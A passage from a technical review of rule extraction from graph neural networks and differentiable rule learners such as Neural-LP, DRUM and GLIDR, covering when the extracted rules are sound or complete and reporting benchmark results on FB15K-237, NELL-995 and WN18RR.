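| all three | A(a), R(a, a), B(a) | 0.8 | no |

The rule fails because y and z can name the same node, which the network counts only once. Adding the condition y ≠ z removes the last two cases, and the rule passes.

Five runs are enough because the network is monotonic, so neither new names nor further facts can remove a prediction. If a network has negative weights, a failed run still refutes the rule, but passing every run does not prove it sound, because another fact might lower the score.

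The number of cases grows quickly with the number of variables. Without inequalities, a rule with five variables has 52 cases and a rule with ten has 115,975. Networks that aggregate with max need only one run, on the dataset in which all variables have different constants. Merging two constants never makes such a network lose a prediction, so a rule that passes this case passes all the others.

The check also works for a rule with an empty body, such as "→ H(x)", which assigns H to everything. The test dataset for such a rule contains a constant, and the only known fact about that constant is that an edge leads to it.

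### Explaining one prediction

An easy way to get a sound rule behind a prediction is to replace every constant in the dataset with its own variable, add inequalities between the variables, and use the whole dataset as the rule's body. However, this rule is as long as the dataset and applies to almost no other graph. Tena Cucala and colleagues obtain a much shorter rule in two stages.

The first stage builds the tree-shaped rule described earlier, working backwards from the output channel of the predicted fact. In each layer, the algorithm keeps only the channels that feed a relevant channel through a non-zero weight. For each edge colour, it collects neighbours with non-zero values, largest first, until they account for the whole aggregated value. At the input layer, it adds the relevant properties of each node. Training sets negative weights to zero, so many weights are zero in practice,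 and every zero removes potential conditions from the rule.

Suppose a node a has properties A and C, three R-neighbours with B and one R-neighbour without B. The small network predicts H(a) with a score of 1.4. Property C has no weight and the fourth neighbour contributes nothing, so the first stage leaves both out. The resulting rule requires A and three different R-neighbours with B, which is one more than necessary.

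The second stage removes such surplus conditions. The algorithm ranks the atoms in the body by how much they seem to contribute, because checking every subset for the shortest sound rule is impractical when a body with 30 atoms has over a billion subsets. One ranking scores each atom by running the network on only that atom and the edges that connect it to x. The scores are 0.5 for A(x), 0.3 for each B-atom and 0 for an edge without a B-atom. Another ranking ignores the activation functions and multiplies the weights along each path from input to output.

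The algorithm then builds a new body, starting from an empty one. At each step it adds the highest-ranked remaining atom, with any edges and inequalities that the atom needs, and repeats the soundness check. In the example, the empty body scores 0, A(x) raises the score to 0.5, the first B-neighbour raises it to 0.8 and the second to 1.1. The rule is then sound, so the algorithm stops with the two-neighbour rule.

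The ranking is an estimate, so the final rule may not be the shortest possible, but it is always sound. The rule also gives only one sufficient reason for the prediction. If node *a* had a fourth B-neighbour, the four neighbours alone would be enough for the prediction, but the explanation would not include this reason.

### Extracting a full program

The third algorithm computes an equivalent program for a network that aggregates with max. This is impractical for a network that aggregates with sums, because the soundness check has too many cases.

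The algorithm treats each head predicate separately. It first works backwards through the weights, this time without any dataset, and assembles the largest body that could affect the prediction. Every rule that the program needs has a body contained in this one. The algorithm then searches these smaller bodies, starting with the empty one:

1. Pick a candidate body and check whether the rule is sound.
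2. If it is sound, keep the rule. Any longer body that contains this one would be redundant, so the search does not extend it.
3. If it is unsound, discard it along with all candidates contained in it, and add the bodies that extend a discarded candidate by one atom.
4. Stop when no candidates remain.

In the small network with max aggregation and a threshold of 0.7, the largest relevant body for H is A(x) ∧ R(x, y) ∧ B(y). There are six candidate bodies, since a body can include A(x) or not, and can require no neighbour, any neighbour or a neighbour with B. The full body scores 0.8 and the other five score at most 0.5, so the program for H consists of the one-neighbour rule.

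The theorem's general size limit would allow far more candidates. For a network with one layer, one edge colour and three channels, Tena Cucala and colleagues count 5,832 possible bodies for each head predicate. The search is feasible only because most of the weights are zero.

### Results on twelve benchmarks

Tena Cucala and colleagues tested the methods on twelve benchmarks derived from three knowledge graphs: FB15K-237 (general encyclopedic facts), NELL-995 (facts that software collected from web pages) and WN18RR (relations between English words). The test graphs can include entities that never occur in the training graphs. Half of the test facts are true and half are random false ones, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

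The monotonic networks have two layers and aggregate with either sum or max. For comparison, the researchers trained a variant of R-GCN with sum aggregation and unrestricted weights. The last two columns of the table are for the monotonic max networks, and a dash means the full extraction did not finish within 12 hours.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, monotonic sum | Accuracy, monotonic max | Accuracy, unrestricted | Median atoms per explanation | Full program |
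|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 v1 | 74.5% | 77.5% | 70.3% | 7 | – |
| FB15K-237 v2 | 78.1% | 81.0% | 74.3% | 4 | – |
| FB15K-237 v3 | 83.2% | 78.6% | 85.6% | 6 | – |
| FB15K-237 v4 | 84.4% | 83.2% | 73.8% | 12 | – |
| NELL-995 v1 | 91.2% | 89.4% | 58.9% | 1 | – |
| NELL-995 v2 | 73.9% | 71.0% | 70.5% | 4 | – |
| NELL-995 v3 | 43.9% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 4 | 142 rules, 1 minute |
| NELL-995 v4 | 81.6% | 80.4% | 72.5% | 4 | – |
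| WN18RR v1 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 90.3% | 1 | 2,340 rules, 54 minutes |
| WN18RR v2 | 91.9% | 92.0% | 90.9% | 1 | 11,843 rules, 13 minutes |
| WN18RR v3 | 79.6% | 79.9% | 78.7% | 1 | – |
| WN18RR v4 | 91.7% | 91.5% | 90.3% | 1 | 5,693 rules, 55 minutes |

Both kinds of monotonic network were more accurate than the unrestricted one on ten of the twelve benchmarks. Developers did not have to give up accuracy to get provable rules on these datasets, but the restriction reduces accuracy on artificial data generated partly from rules with exceptions.

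Explaining single predictions was fast. For each benchmark, the researchers picked ten predictions of the max network and extracted a rule for each. All ten took between 10 and 21 seconds on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The median rule length ranged from 1 to 12 body atoms across the benchmarks and was four or fewer on nine of them.

Full extraction succeeded for only four of the twelve networks. It failed on all versions of FB15K-237, which has far more predicates than WN18RR and therefore far more candidate rules.

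The shortest program, with 142 rules, was extracted from the worst network. On NELL-995 v3, the max network recognised 87.4% of the true facts, but only 47.8% of the facts it accepted were true. The test set had equal numbers of true and false facts, so the network accepted about 95% of the false ones. A network that predicts almost everything can have a compact program, because very general rules are sound for it and make the more specific ones redundant.

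### Sound rules that look wrong

Some of the rules that Tena Cucala and colleagues extracted are doubtful as statements about the world. According to one, an organisation later fires the top members it has hired. The network applies this rule whether or not any firing took place.

Other extracted rules, about awards, include conditions that seem irrelevant to the award, but the rules need them to be sound because the network's decisions depend on them. Suppose property A in the small network meant "was born in March". The two-neighbour rule would then nominate people who were born in March and have two prize-winning co-authors. Without the birth month, the rule would also nominate people with two such co-authors who were born in other months, but they score only 0.6, and the network does not nominate them.

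### Networks with scoring functions

The networks in the table all use an encoding that lets them predict a fact about two entities only if some other fact already joins them. Most GNNs for knowledge graphs instead compute a vector for each entity, and a scoring function then rates every possible pair.

Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, extended rule extraction to this design. One of the scoring functions they consider is RESCAL, which rates a fact R(a, b) as follows:

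score = Σ over i, j of M(i, j) · hᵢ · tⱼ

Here h is the vector of a, t is the vector of b, and M is a matrix of learned weights for the predicate R. The model predicts the fact if the score reaches a threshold. If a monotonic GNN produces the vectors and M has no negative entries, adding facts cannot lower the score. The whole model is then monotonic, and the soundness check works as before, except that the rule's head has two variables.

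Some scoring functions cannot be made monotonic by restricting the learned vectors. TransE, for example, gives a high score when h plus a vector for the predicate is close to t, so increasing a component of h can raise or lower the score.

Equivalent programs exist for networks with max aggregation and any monotonic scoring function, and for networks with sum aggregation and RESCAL-type scoring functions. The rules in these programs are unusual in that their bodies consist of one tree of conditions on x and another on y, with no variables shared between the two trees.

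This affects the rule that people live in the town where their employer is based:

worksFor(x, y) ∧ basedIn(y, z) → livesIn(x, z)

A scoring function can connect a person with a town that no fact links to them, so this rule can be sound. But Morris and colleagues show that, in a network with max, a rule of this kind is sound only if a more general one is sound too, for example:

worksFor(x, y1) ∧ basedIn(y2, z) → livesIn(x, z)

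This rule implies that everyone who works for a firm lives in every town where a firm is based. The person's vector can encode that she works for a firm, and the town's vector can encode that a firm is based there, but the scoring function cannot determine whether it is the same firm.

Some scoring functions impose additional rules. DistMult is a version of RESCAL that uses only the diagonal of M, so exchanging h and t does not change the score. A DistMult model that predicts livesIn(ann, leeds) therefore also predicts livesIn(leeds, ann).

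Morris and colleagues combined two-layer networks with four scoring functions and trained each combination five times. On three of the standard benchmarks, monotonic max networks were more accurate than unrestricted ones in ten of twelve comparisons. With the RESCAL scoring function, for instance, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 91.0% on FB15K-237 v1 and from 91.5% to 95.8% on WN18RR v1. Both exceptions used NAM, a scoring function that is itself a small neural network.

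These gains are less convincing than they look. On FB15K-237 v1, the unrestricted RESCAL model had a precision-recall score of 0.96 on the validation data, compared with 0.61 for the monotonic model. But on the test data, the unrestricted model accepted most of the false facts as well as nearly all the true ones. Morris and colleagues suspect overfitting. The decision threshold, which they chose on the validation data, may also have been wrong for the test data.

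The researchers also checked every possible rule with one or two body atoms, except on FB15K-237 v1, which had so many predicates that they checked only one-atom rules. For the monotonic RESCAL model on WN18RR v1, an average of 52 of the 405 one-atom rules were sound. With NAM on NELL-995 v1, the figure was 970 of 980, and about 95% of the two-atom rules were also sound. This model found every true fact in the test set, but its accuracy was only 53%. Every rule is sound for a network that predicts every fact, so a large number of sound rules is not evidence that a network has learned anything useful.

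### Networks with mean aggregation

Mean aggregation is a common default in GNNs, but the soundness check doesn't work with it. In the mean version of the small network, a node with A and one B-neighbour scores 0.8. Adding a second neighbour that lacks B lowers the score to 0.65, so if the threshold is 0.75, the network no longer predicts H.

The one-neighbour rule, A(x) ∧ R(x, y) ∧ B(y) → H(x), is therefore unsound for this network. But it would pass the check, because the score is 0.8 whether x and y stand for different nodes or the same one. The check uses only the facts in the rule's body, so it misses neighbours that are not in the rule.

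Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, identified which rules can be sound despite this effect. They kept the weights non-negative, so that only the mean could cause a network to lose predictions. They proved that the conditions of a sound rule without negation reduce to two kinds. The rule can require the node itself to have certain properties, and to have at least one neighbour along certain kinds of edges. Further conditions on the neighbours' properties or number are unnecessary.

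The proof dilutes the mean. Take a node with A and one B-neighbour, and add m neighbours without any properties. The score is now

0.5 + 0.3 / (m + 1)

and it approaches 0.5 as m grows. If the one-neighbour rule is sound, the score must reach the threshold for every m, which is possible only if the threshold is 0.5 or lower. But then A alone is enough for the prediction. The simpler rule A(x) → H(x) is also sound, and the condition on the neighbour is redundant.

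This argument assumes that the network makes a prediction when the score equals the threshold. If the score had to exceed 0.5, the one-neighbour rule would still be sound, because 0.3 / (m + 1) is always positive, but A(x) → H(x) would not be. Morris and Horrocks note that the strict version leads to entirely different results.

Rules of the simple form are easy to check. Each check uses a dataset in which a node a has the required properties and an edge of each required kind leads from a to a single node b, which has no properties. The rule is sound if and only if the network predicts the rule's head for a on this dataset.

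No full program exists for some of these networks. With a threshold of 0.65, the small network would predict H for nodes with A if at least half of their neighbours had B. First-order logic cannot express "at least half", so no finite set of first-order rules is equivalent to the network.

Morris and Horrocks prove that every individual prediction still has a sound explanation, provided that the rules can limit the number of neighbours. For the node that scored 0.8, such a rule would be "x has A and exactly one R-neighbour, and that neighbour has B". This rule does not apply if x has a second R-neighbour, so no other neighbour can lower the mean. For a network with several layers, the rule also has to fix the number of neighbours of each neighbour, and so on.

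In their experiments, non-negative weights raised the accuracy of mean networks on three standard benchmarks, from 75.2% to 93.4% on NELL-995 v1 and by two to three percentage points on the other two. On LUBM, a benchmark of artificial data about universities, accuracy fell from 97.1% to 91.5%.

The accurate networks often had few sound rules of the simple form. On WN18RR v1, an exhaustive search found none, although the networks averaged 95.5% accuracy. On NELL-995 v1, a search limited to two conditions found an average of one rule per network. The researchers suggest using max or sum aggregation instead when provable soundness is required.

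On LUBM, the researchers extracted explanations for 1,990 correct predictions. Explanations that described each node's surroundings in full had 25 conditions on average. When the researchers tried the simple rules first, those rules explained all but 22 of the predictions, and the average fell to 11 conditions.

Some of the simple rules showed faults in the networks. One rule has an empty body, so it classifies everything as a publication. In LUBM, no edges lead to publications, and these networks passed information only along incoming edges, so a network had to recognise a publication from a lack of information. With non-negative weights, it could do so only by predicting "publication" for a node with no properties and no incoming edges. Adding information could not reverse that prediction, so the network made it for every other node too.

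The networks had also learned the reasonable rule that research assistants are graduate students, along with its faulty converse, that graduate students are research assistants. Neither fault was apparent from the accuracy of 91.5%. On FB15K-237 v1, each network had an average of 29 rules with empty bodies, which made it predict that many relations for every pair of entities it considered.

### Are thousands of exact rules any use?

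The program for WN18RR v2 has 11,843 rules. Reading them at one a minute would take almost 200 hours, and few people could then say what the network does. An exact translation can be as hard to understand as the network itself, and a reader may learn more from a short decision tree that agrees with the network 95% of the time.

Most users arguably never need the whole program. A user who asks why the network made a particular prediction gets a single rule, which typically has only one condition for the WN18RR networks. This works well for questioning one decision, but it does not help a regulator or developer who has to know how the network will behave on new cases.

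Another option is to approximate the network with only some of the rules, for example by stopping the extraction after an hour or keeping the hundred rules that apply most often. Each extracted rule has been proved sound, so the smaller program still never derives anything the network does not predict. However, it is no longer complete, so it will miss some of the network's predictions.

Developers can also check whether a network follows a particular rule without extracting any rules from it. For example, they can write down the rule that a recommender always suggests other novels by an author the reader likes, and then check it. For a network with max, this takes a single run. The check also works for the eight networks whose full program extraction did not finish in 12 hours. However, someone has to think of the rule first, and probably no one would think to test whether everything is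 a publication.

The check is also limited to what a network will definitely predict, while safety requirements are often prohibitions, such as "never recommend a loan to someone under eighteen". A monotonic network cannot satisfy this requirement if it ever recommends a loan to anyone, because adding a fact never removes a prediction. The network would still recommend the loan after the fact that the applicant is under eighteen was added.

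## Models built to contain rules, and whether the rules read from them are right

The methods described so far work out rules from the weights of a trained GNN. Some researchers instead design a model whose weights represent rules, so that training chooses the rules and their strengths. They then print the rules with the largest weights. For two influential models of this kind, Neural-LP and DRUM, however, the printed rules account for only a small part of what the model predicts.

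### A soft choice of relation at every step

Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, introduced Neural-LP, which learns chain rules for completing knowledge graphs. A chain rule follows a path from one entity to another:

r1(x, y) ∧ r2(y, z) → h(x, z)

Neural networks learn through small adjustments, but a rule either contains a relation or it does not, so it can't be improved this way. Neural-LP instead uses every relation at every step, each with its own weight, and training gradually shifts the weights towards the relations that help.

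For each relation r, the model has a matrix with a row and a column for every entity. The entry in row a and column b is 1 if r(a, b) is a fact and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the matrices of r1 and r2 gives a new matrix, whose entry in row a and column c is the number of paths from a to c that follow r1 and then r2.

Suppose there are two relations, and at both of two steps the model gives r1 the weight 0.6 and r2 the weight 0.4. The scores for h are then the entries of this product:

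(0.6·M₁ + 0.4·M₂) · (0.6·M₁ + 0.4·M₂) = 0.36·M₁M₁ + 0.24·M₁M₂ + 0.24·M₂M₁ + 0.16·M₂M₂

Each term on the right corresponds to one chain rule, and its coefficient is that rule's confidence. The model starts from one entity and passes numbers along the edges, without ever multiplying out the brackets. It keeps one number per entity, much like a GNN with a single channel.

This product only covers rules with exactly two steps. To allow shorter ones, the full model stores the result of every step, and each new step starts from a weighted average of all earlier results:

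u₀ = a vector with 1 for the starting entity and 0 elsewhere

u(t) = Σ over k of a(t, k) · Mₖ · ( Σ over s < t of b(t, s) · u(s) )

final scores = Σ over s of b(T+1, s) · u(s)

The weights a determine the relation, and the weights b determine which earlier result to continue from. Steps can be skipped, so a rule can have any length up to the maximum T. A small recurrent network produces both sets of weights for each head relation. The weights are positive and each set adds up to 1, so the confidences of all rules for one head relation also add up to 1. With 237 relations, 56,169 two-step chains share this total with the shorter rules, so most confidences are tiny.

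### Reading off the rules

To recover the rules, Yang and colleagues multiply out the brackets after all. Their algorithm starts with an empty rule of confidence 1. At each step it extends every partial rule by every relation and multiplies the confidence by the matching weights. For the place where somebody married, the printed list includes these rules:

| Confidence | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | nationality(x, y) ∧ contains(y, z) → marriage_location(x, z) |
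| 0.35 | nationality(x, y) → marriage_location(x, y) |
| 0.24 | place_lived(x, y) ∧ contains(y, z) → marriage_location(x, z) |

The researchers divided each of these confidences by the largest one for the same head relation, so the top rule always gets 1.00. In the small example, r1-r1 would appear with 1.00 and r1-r2 with 0.67. A reader could not tell from these figures whether either rule is strong enough to produce a prediction by itself.

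The matrix products add a rule's confidence to a candidate's score once for every matching path. If three r1-r2 paths lead from a to c, the rule contributes 0.72, three times its confidence of 0.24. This differs slightly from Yang and colleagues' description of the score as the sum of the confidences of the rules that imply the candidate, which would count each rule once.

### Why the printed rules can be wrong

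Neural-LP was designed to rank candidate answers, while a Datalog rule simply derives a fact or does not. For their 2022 analysis, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, therefore let the model predict a fact when its score exceeds a threshold β. The extraction algorithm has a cut-off of its own and prints only the rules with a higher confidence. With β = 0.3, the small example gives these results for two cut-offs:

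| Paths from a to c | Score | Model | Rules above 0.3 | Rules above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one r1-r1 | 0.36 | h | h | h |
| one r1-r2 | 0.24 | no | no | h |
| one r1-r2 and one r2-r1 | 0.48 | h | no | h |
| two r1-r2 | 0.48 | h | no | h |
| one r2-r2 | 0.16 | no | no | no |
| two r2-r2 | 0.32 | h | no | no |

A cut-off of 0.3 leaves only the r1-r1 rule, which is sound but misses every prediction that depends on several weaker paths. A cut-off of 0.2 also admits r1-r2 and r2-r1, which are unsound because the model does not predict h from just one such path. The list is still incomplete, because it misses pairs with two r2-r2 paths. A cut-off of 0.1 would make it complete, but the rules would then derive h for every pair with any two-step path.

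Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that a cut-off of at least β always gives sound rules. All the weights are non-negative, so the terms summed in the score cannot cancel. If a printed rule matches, its term alone exceeds β. For lower cut-offs, they give a model whose printed rule is unsound.

They also prove that some Neural-LP models have no equivalent Datalog program, so no extraction method can produce one. The same argument showed that inequalities are necessary for GNNs with sums. Merging two r1-r2 paths into one lowers the score from 0.48 to 0.24, so the model no longer makes a prediction that a Datalog program without inequalities would still make.

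Part of the problem is that the model and the algorithm treat confidences differently. The model can often reach the same short rule by several routes, for instance by using the first step and skipping the second, or the other way round. It adds up the confidences of these routes, while the algorithm compares each one with the cut-off separately. In the example, two routes with confidence 0.2 each would make a one-step rule sound, but the algorithm would not output it at a cut-off of 0.3. If the algorithm also added up the confidences, that would fix this problem but not the one with the paths.

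### DRUM and the rules that mixing creates

*DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019) discusses another consequence of the soft choice. Suppose that only r1-r1 and r2-r2 are correct rules for h. The small model gives them 0.36 and 0.16, but it also gives 0.24 to each of the mixed chains, r1-r2 and r2-r1, which are both wrong. Different weights would not help much, because if the model gives any weight to both correct rules, at least one mixed chain gets at least as much weight as the weaker correct rule.

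Sadeghian and colleagues prove this for chains of any fixed length. For example, if a model of this form learns two three-step rules that share no relation at any step, it also learns at least two other rules, each at least as strong as the weaker of the original two. Neural-LP has the same limitation for rules of the maximum length.

DRUM adds up several products, each with its own weights. One product can put all its weight on r1-r1 and another on r2-r2, so the mixed chains get none. An additional relation that links every entity to itself lets DRUM represent shorter rules too. With enough products, DRUM can represent any list of chain rules with any confidences. The proof uses one product per rule, but the experiments used three or four products, so a head relation with many rules may still get some mixed ones.

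The change improved predictions. With rules of up to three steps, DRUM ranked the correct answer first for 91% of queries on Family, a dataset of kinship facts, compared with 80% for Neural-LP.

But DRUM still adds up paths. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, prove the same two results for it, that a cut-off of at least β gives sound rules and that some DRUM models have no equivalent Datalog program. In one of their examples, a model diagnoses flu in patients who have been in contact with other flu patients. Each contact adds 1 to the score and the threshold is 1.5, so a diagnosis requires at least two contacts. The rule that one contact is enough has a confidence of 1 but is unsound. A cut-off at the threshold removes it and leaves no rules to explain the diagnosis.

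### How much the rules leave out in practice

These counterexamples matter mainly if trained models often rely on several weak paths. Tena Cucala and colleagues tested this by training Neural-LP on the twelve benchmarks that they also used for monotonic GNNs. They extracted every rule with a confidence above the prediction threshold, then counted how many of the model's predictions on the test graphs the rules derived. The rules often derived less than 3% of the predictions on the FB15K-237 and NELL-995 benchmarks, and typically between 5% and 30% on WN18RR.

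Much of this is because the rules have small confidences. In a model with three steps, a rule's confidence is the product of seven weights, most of which are below 0.5. Seven factors of 0.5 multiply to about 0.008, so few rules reach a cut-off of 0.01, even though many rules below the cut-off can together easily raise a score above it.

DRUM did no better. Wang and colleagues tried four thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.1, and the sound rules derived at most 7% of the model's predictions on each of the twelve benchmarks. On two versions of FB15K-237, they derived none at the two higher thresholds. Every missed prediction is a counterexample to completeness, so a low score proves that the rules are incomplete, while a high score would not prove that they are complete.

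### Repairing the model or the rules

One remedy, used in Tena Cucala and colleagues' max-Neural-LP, is to replace every sum with a maximum, so that a candidate's score is the confidence of its single best path. A pair with one r1-r2 path and one r2-r1 path now scores 0.24, so the model no longer predicts h for it. The r1-r1 rule alone is then a program equivalent to the model. In general, any score above β comes from one rule with confidence above β, and the original extraction algorithm outputs exactly the rules with confidence above β.

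Max-Neural-LP performed about as well as Neural-LP on the twelve benchmarks and took about as long to train. Both models found few of the missing facts, partly because many of these facts connect entities more than three steps apart, and the models can only follow paths of up to three steps.

Another remedy is to keep the model and use richer rules. Wang and colleagues extract rules that can require several different paths, with inequalities to keep the paths apart. The flu model becomes a single rule:

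contact(x, y) ∧ diagnose(y, z) ∧ contact(x, w) ∧ diagnose(w, z) ∧ y ≠ w → diagnose(x, z)

A rule only needs to count paths up to a limit, as with the cap on neighbours in monotonic GNNs. If each path of a certain kind adds c to the score, then ⌊β/c⌋ + 1 such paths are always enough to bring the score above β. In the small example, the limit is one path for r1-r1 and two for each of the other chains. Checking all combinations within these limits and dropping the redundant ones leaves seven rules. One requires an r1-r1 path, and the other six cover every way of having two paths of the remaining kinds.

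The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. The first WN18RR benchmark has nine relations, or 18 if a path can also follow them backwards, so there are 324 possible two-step chains. If a rule can require zero, one or two paths of each kind, there are more than 10¹⁵⁴ combinations for each head relation. For this reason, Wang and colleagues did not run the full extraction on their trained DRUM models.

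A version of the method for a fixed dataset needs less computation. It produces one rule for each of the model's predictions on that dataset, using all the paths that support the prediction. The rules are sound on every graph but guaranteed to be complete only on this dataset. Extraction took less than three minutes on every benchmark, including one whose graph contained 1.5 million relevant paths. However, the rules can be very long, and new facts may lead to predictions that none of them explains.

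Wang and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of DRUM. SMDRUM takes the best path within each of its products and then adds up the products. It can still combine different kinds of evidence, such as a patient having a fever and having met someone with flu. MMDRUM uses a maximum throughout, so each prediction depends on only one chain. It cannot express a rule such as "people are citizens of a country if they were born there and live there". The table below shows F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true facts that the model finds.

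| Benchmark | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 v1 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| NELL-995 v1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| WN18RR v1 | 74.8 | 71.0 | 68.4 |
| WN18RR v3 | 43.4 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

The accuracy lost in exchange for exact rules depends heavily on the data. MMDRUM, the simplest of the three models, was the best on Family but missed most of the true facts on NELL-995 v1. Extracting an equivalent program from it took about ten seconds at most. For SMDRUM with three-step rules, extraction had not finished after three hours on FB15K-237 v1, so in practice SMDRUM loses some accuracy without yielding a full program.

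### Rules that look right to people

Before these analyses, researchers mostly judged extracted rules by reading them. Sadeghian and colleagues asked two computer science students to go through the rules for three kinship relations, sorted by confidence, and to stop at the first one that seemed wrong. The students did not know which system had produced which list. They accepted this many rules before the first error:

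| Head relation | Neural-LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| father | 2 | 5 |
| sister | 3 | 10 |
| uncle | 6 | 6 |

This study is small, with two readers and three relations, and even careful readers can miss errors. One of DRUM's top three rules for "brother" is nephew(x, y) ∧ nephew(z, y) → brother(z, x). If nephew(x, y) means that x is a nephew of y, the rule implies that any two nephews of the same person are brothers, though they could be cousins.

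The students judged whether the rules are true of families. They had no information about what the models predict, so their answers could not show whether the rules describe the models. One of Neural-LP's top rules for "son" is that a brother is a son, which is absurd as a claim about families. Sadeghian and colleagues' theorem shows that such a rule gets a high confidence because it shares a relation with a stronger rule, and Neural-LP does add the rule's weight to the score. Removing the rule would therefore make the list a less accurate description of the model, even though readers would like the list better.

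Conversely, a doctor would probably accept the rule that contact with one flu patient suggests flu, but the flu model does not follow it.

### Partly symbolic models

Neural-LP and DRUM are limited to chains. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) extends the soft choice to rules whose bodies can branch and form cycles. A GLIDR rule has a fixed number of variables, and each pair of variables has a slot that holds a weighted blend of all relations, plus an option that imposes no condition. The model keeps a list of candidate entities for each variable and repeatedly lowers the values of candidates that fit badly with the neighbouring variables.

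To get readable rules, Johnson and colleagues keep only the relations with the largest weights in each slot, which changes the predictions considerably. On Family, the blended model ranked the correct answer first for 93.2% of queries, and the extracted rules did so for 68.4%. The share fell from 87.8% to 71.2% on UMLS, a biomedical dataset, and from 73.5% to 61.7% on Kinships, which records kinship terms in an Aboriginal community in Australia. The extracted rules are still useful predictors, but they clearly differ from the trained model.

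These predictions also depend on weights that are not part of the extracted rules. GLIDR learns eight rules for each head relation and ranks answers by a weighted sum of the rules' scores. Each rule's weight depends on its error on validation data, so a rule with twice the error of the best one gets half the weight.

GLIDR can also misapply a rule that contains a cycle. Suppose a rule requires x to be linked to one corner of a triangle, but the graph instead contains a ring of six entities, with x linked to two opposite ones. Every entity in the ring has suitable neighbours, so GLIDR's local checks all succeed, whereas a Datalog system would find no triangle and reject the rule. For rules without cycles, the checks are exact once each slot holds a single relation.

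LogiX-GIN, which Ragno and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines logic with a GNN in another way. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model constrains the GNN's structure to make it interpretable but keeps the numerical message passing. Its rules need the same scrutiny as GLIDR's, because they describe the model fully only if they account for the numbers that the GNN computes.

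### Models in which the rules make the prediction

Other systems use a neural network to propose rules and then make predictions with those rules. RNNLogic (Qu et al., 2021) trains a rule generator together with a predictor that uses the generated rules. *Combining Rules and Embeddings via Neuro-Symbolic AI for Knowledge Base Completion* (2021) classifies RNNLogic as a mixture of paths, and Neural-LP and DRUM as mixtures of relations. Because RNNLogic selects whole chains of relations, it can learn r1-r1 and r2-r2 without also learning r1-r2.

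Choosing whole chains does not determine how the rules combine. If two rules each add 0.24 to a candidate's score and the threshold is 0.3, neither rule is sound alone, again because both are needed to reach the threshold. A full description of such a predictor must include the weights and how it adds them up.

One version of RNNLogic also uses embeddings, learned vectors for individual entities that are entirely separate from the rules. Johnson and colleagues' comparison uses mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second and so on. Without embeddings, RNNLogic scores 0.75 instead of 0.84 on UMLS and 0.29 instead of 0.34 on FB15K-237. An explanation that lists only the rules would leave out whatever produces this difference.

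*Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer generator called GRiD. It represents a rule body as a table that gives the relation between each pair of variables. A diffusion model starts from a random table and removes the noise step by step, as image generators do. The researchers first train the model on small patterns from the knowledge graph, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for good rules.

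The rewards come from measurements on the graph. One is confidence, the share of matches for a rule's body where the graph also contains the head. Neural-LP uses the term differently. If 200 pairs match the body and 150 of them have the head fact, the confidence is 0.75. Another measure is coverage, the share of known head facts that the rule accounts for. Both describe the data and not a network, which is enough for someone who only wants rules about the data. Faithfulness becomes a question again if a completion system ranks answers by combining the rules with weights.

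Geng and colleagues go further and use no message passing. Their system, SymGraph, classifies graphs such as molecules in two stages. It first groups atoms' surroundings by shape, and a decision tree divides each group by features, such as whether a certain position has more than one carbon atom. SymGraph then counts how often each resulting pattern occurs in the molecule, and a second decision tree assigns a class based on the counts. A rule might require at least two occurrences of one pattern and none of another.

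When both stages use a decision tree, the printed rules are the program that runs, so they match the model exactly. Geng and colleagues report better accuracy than existing self-explaining GNNs and training that is 10 to 100 times faster, on ordinary processors.

They also offer a version that generalises better by replacing the second tree with a random forest, in which many trees vote. They call this version a "gray-box" and explain it by ranking the patterns by importance. Each tree is still readable, but no single tree decides the outcome, and the vote raises the same difficulty as the sum of paths in Neural-LP.

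SymGraph's exact rules describe only SymGraph itself. A laboratory that already relies on a trained GNN would have to replace it with SymGraph to benefit from these rules, and they would not explain the old GNN's predictions.

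## Fitting rules to a trained network's predictions

A laboratory that already relies on a trained GNN can keep it and fit rules to its predictions. The rules are a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. This approach does not restrict the network's weights or aggregation.

Most surrogate methods deal with networks that classify whole graphs, such as molecules, and work in four steps:

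1. Collect patterns from the training graphs, such as a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms.
2. Turn each pattern into a predicate that is true or false for a graph.
3. Fit a logical formula over these predicates to the network's outputs.
4. Show the user what each predicate means, usually by drawing a subgraph.

A graph with n nodes can have up to 2ⁿ subgraphs, and the methods differ mainly in how they reduce these to a manageable number of patterns.

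### How LogicXGNN builds its rules

*Extracting Interpretable Logic Rules from Graph Neural Networks* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LogicXGNN, a method that goes through all four steps. Geng, Zhao and colleagues published a revised version, *LogicXGNN*, in 2026.

LogicXGNN builds each predicate from the shape of a node's neighbourhood and information from the node's vector. For a network with L layers, the neighbourhood extends L steps from the node. LogicXGNN hashes its shape into a short code such as "cde85e", and neighbourhoods with the same shape always get the same code.

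These networks classify a graph from the average of its nodes' final vectors. LogicXGNN trains a decision tree on these averages to find the few components that best separate the classes, with a threshold for each. It then applies the same thresholds to each node's final vector, giving the node a 1 for each selected component that reaches its threshold and a 0 for each that doesn't.

Applying a threshold for averages to single nodes loses information. Suppose the threshold is 0.18 and a graph has three nodes, two of which have the value 0.1. If the third node is 0.2, the average is 0.13, which is below the threshold. If it is 0.9, the average is 0.37, which is above it. The network may well treat these two graphs differently, but thresholding gives their nodes the same ones and zeros.

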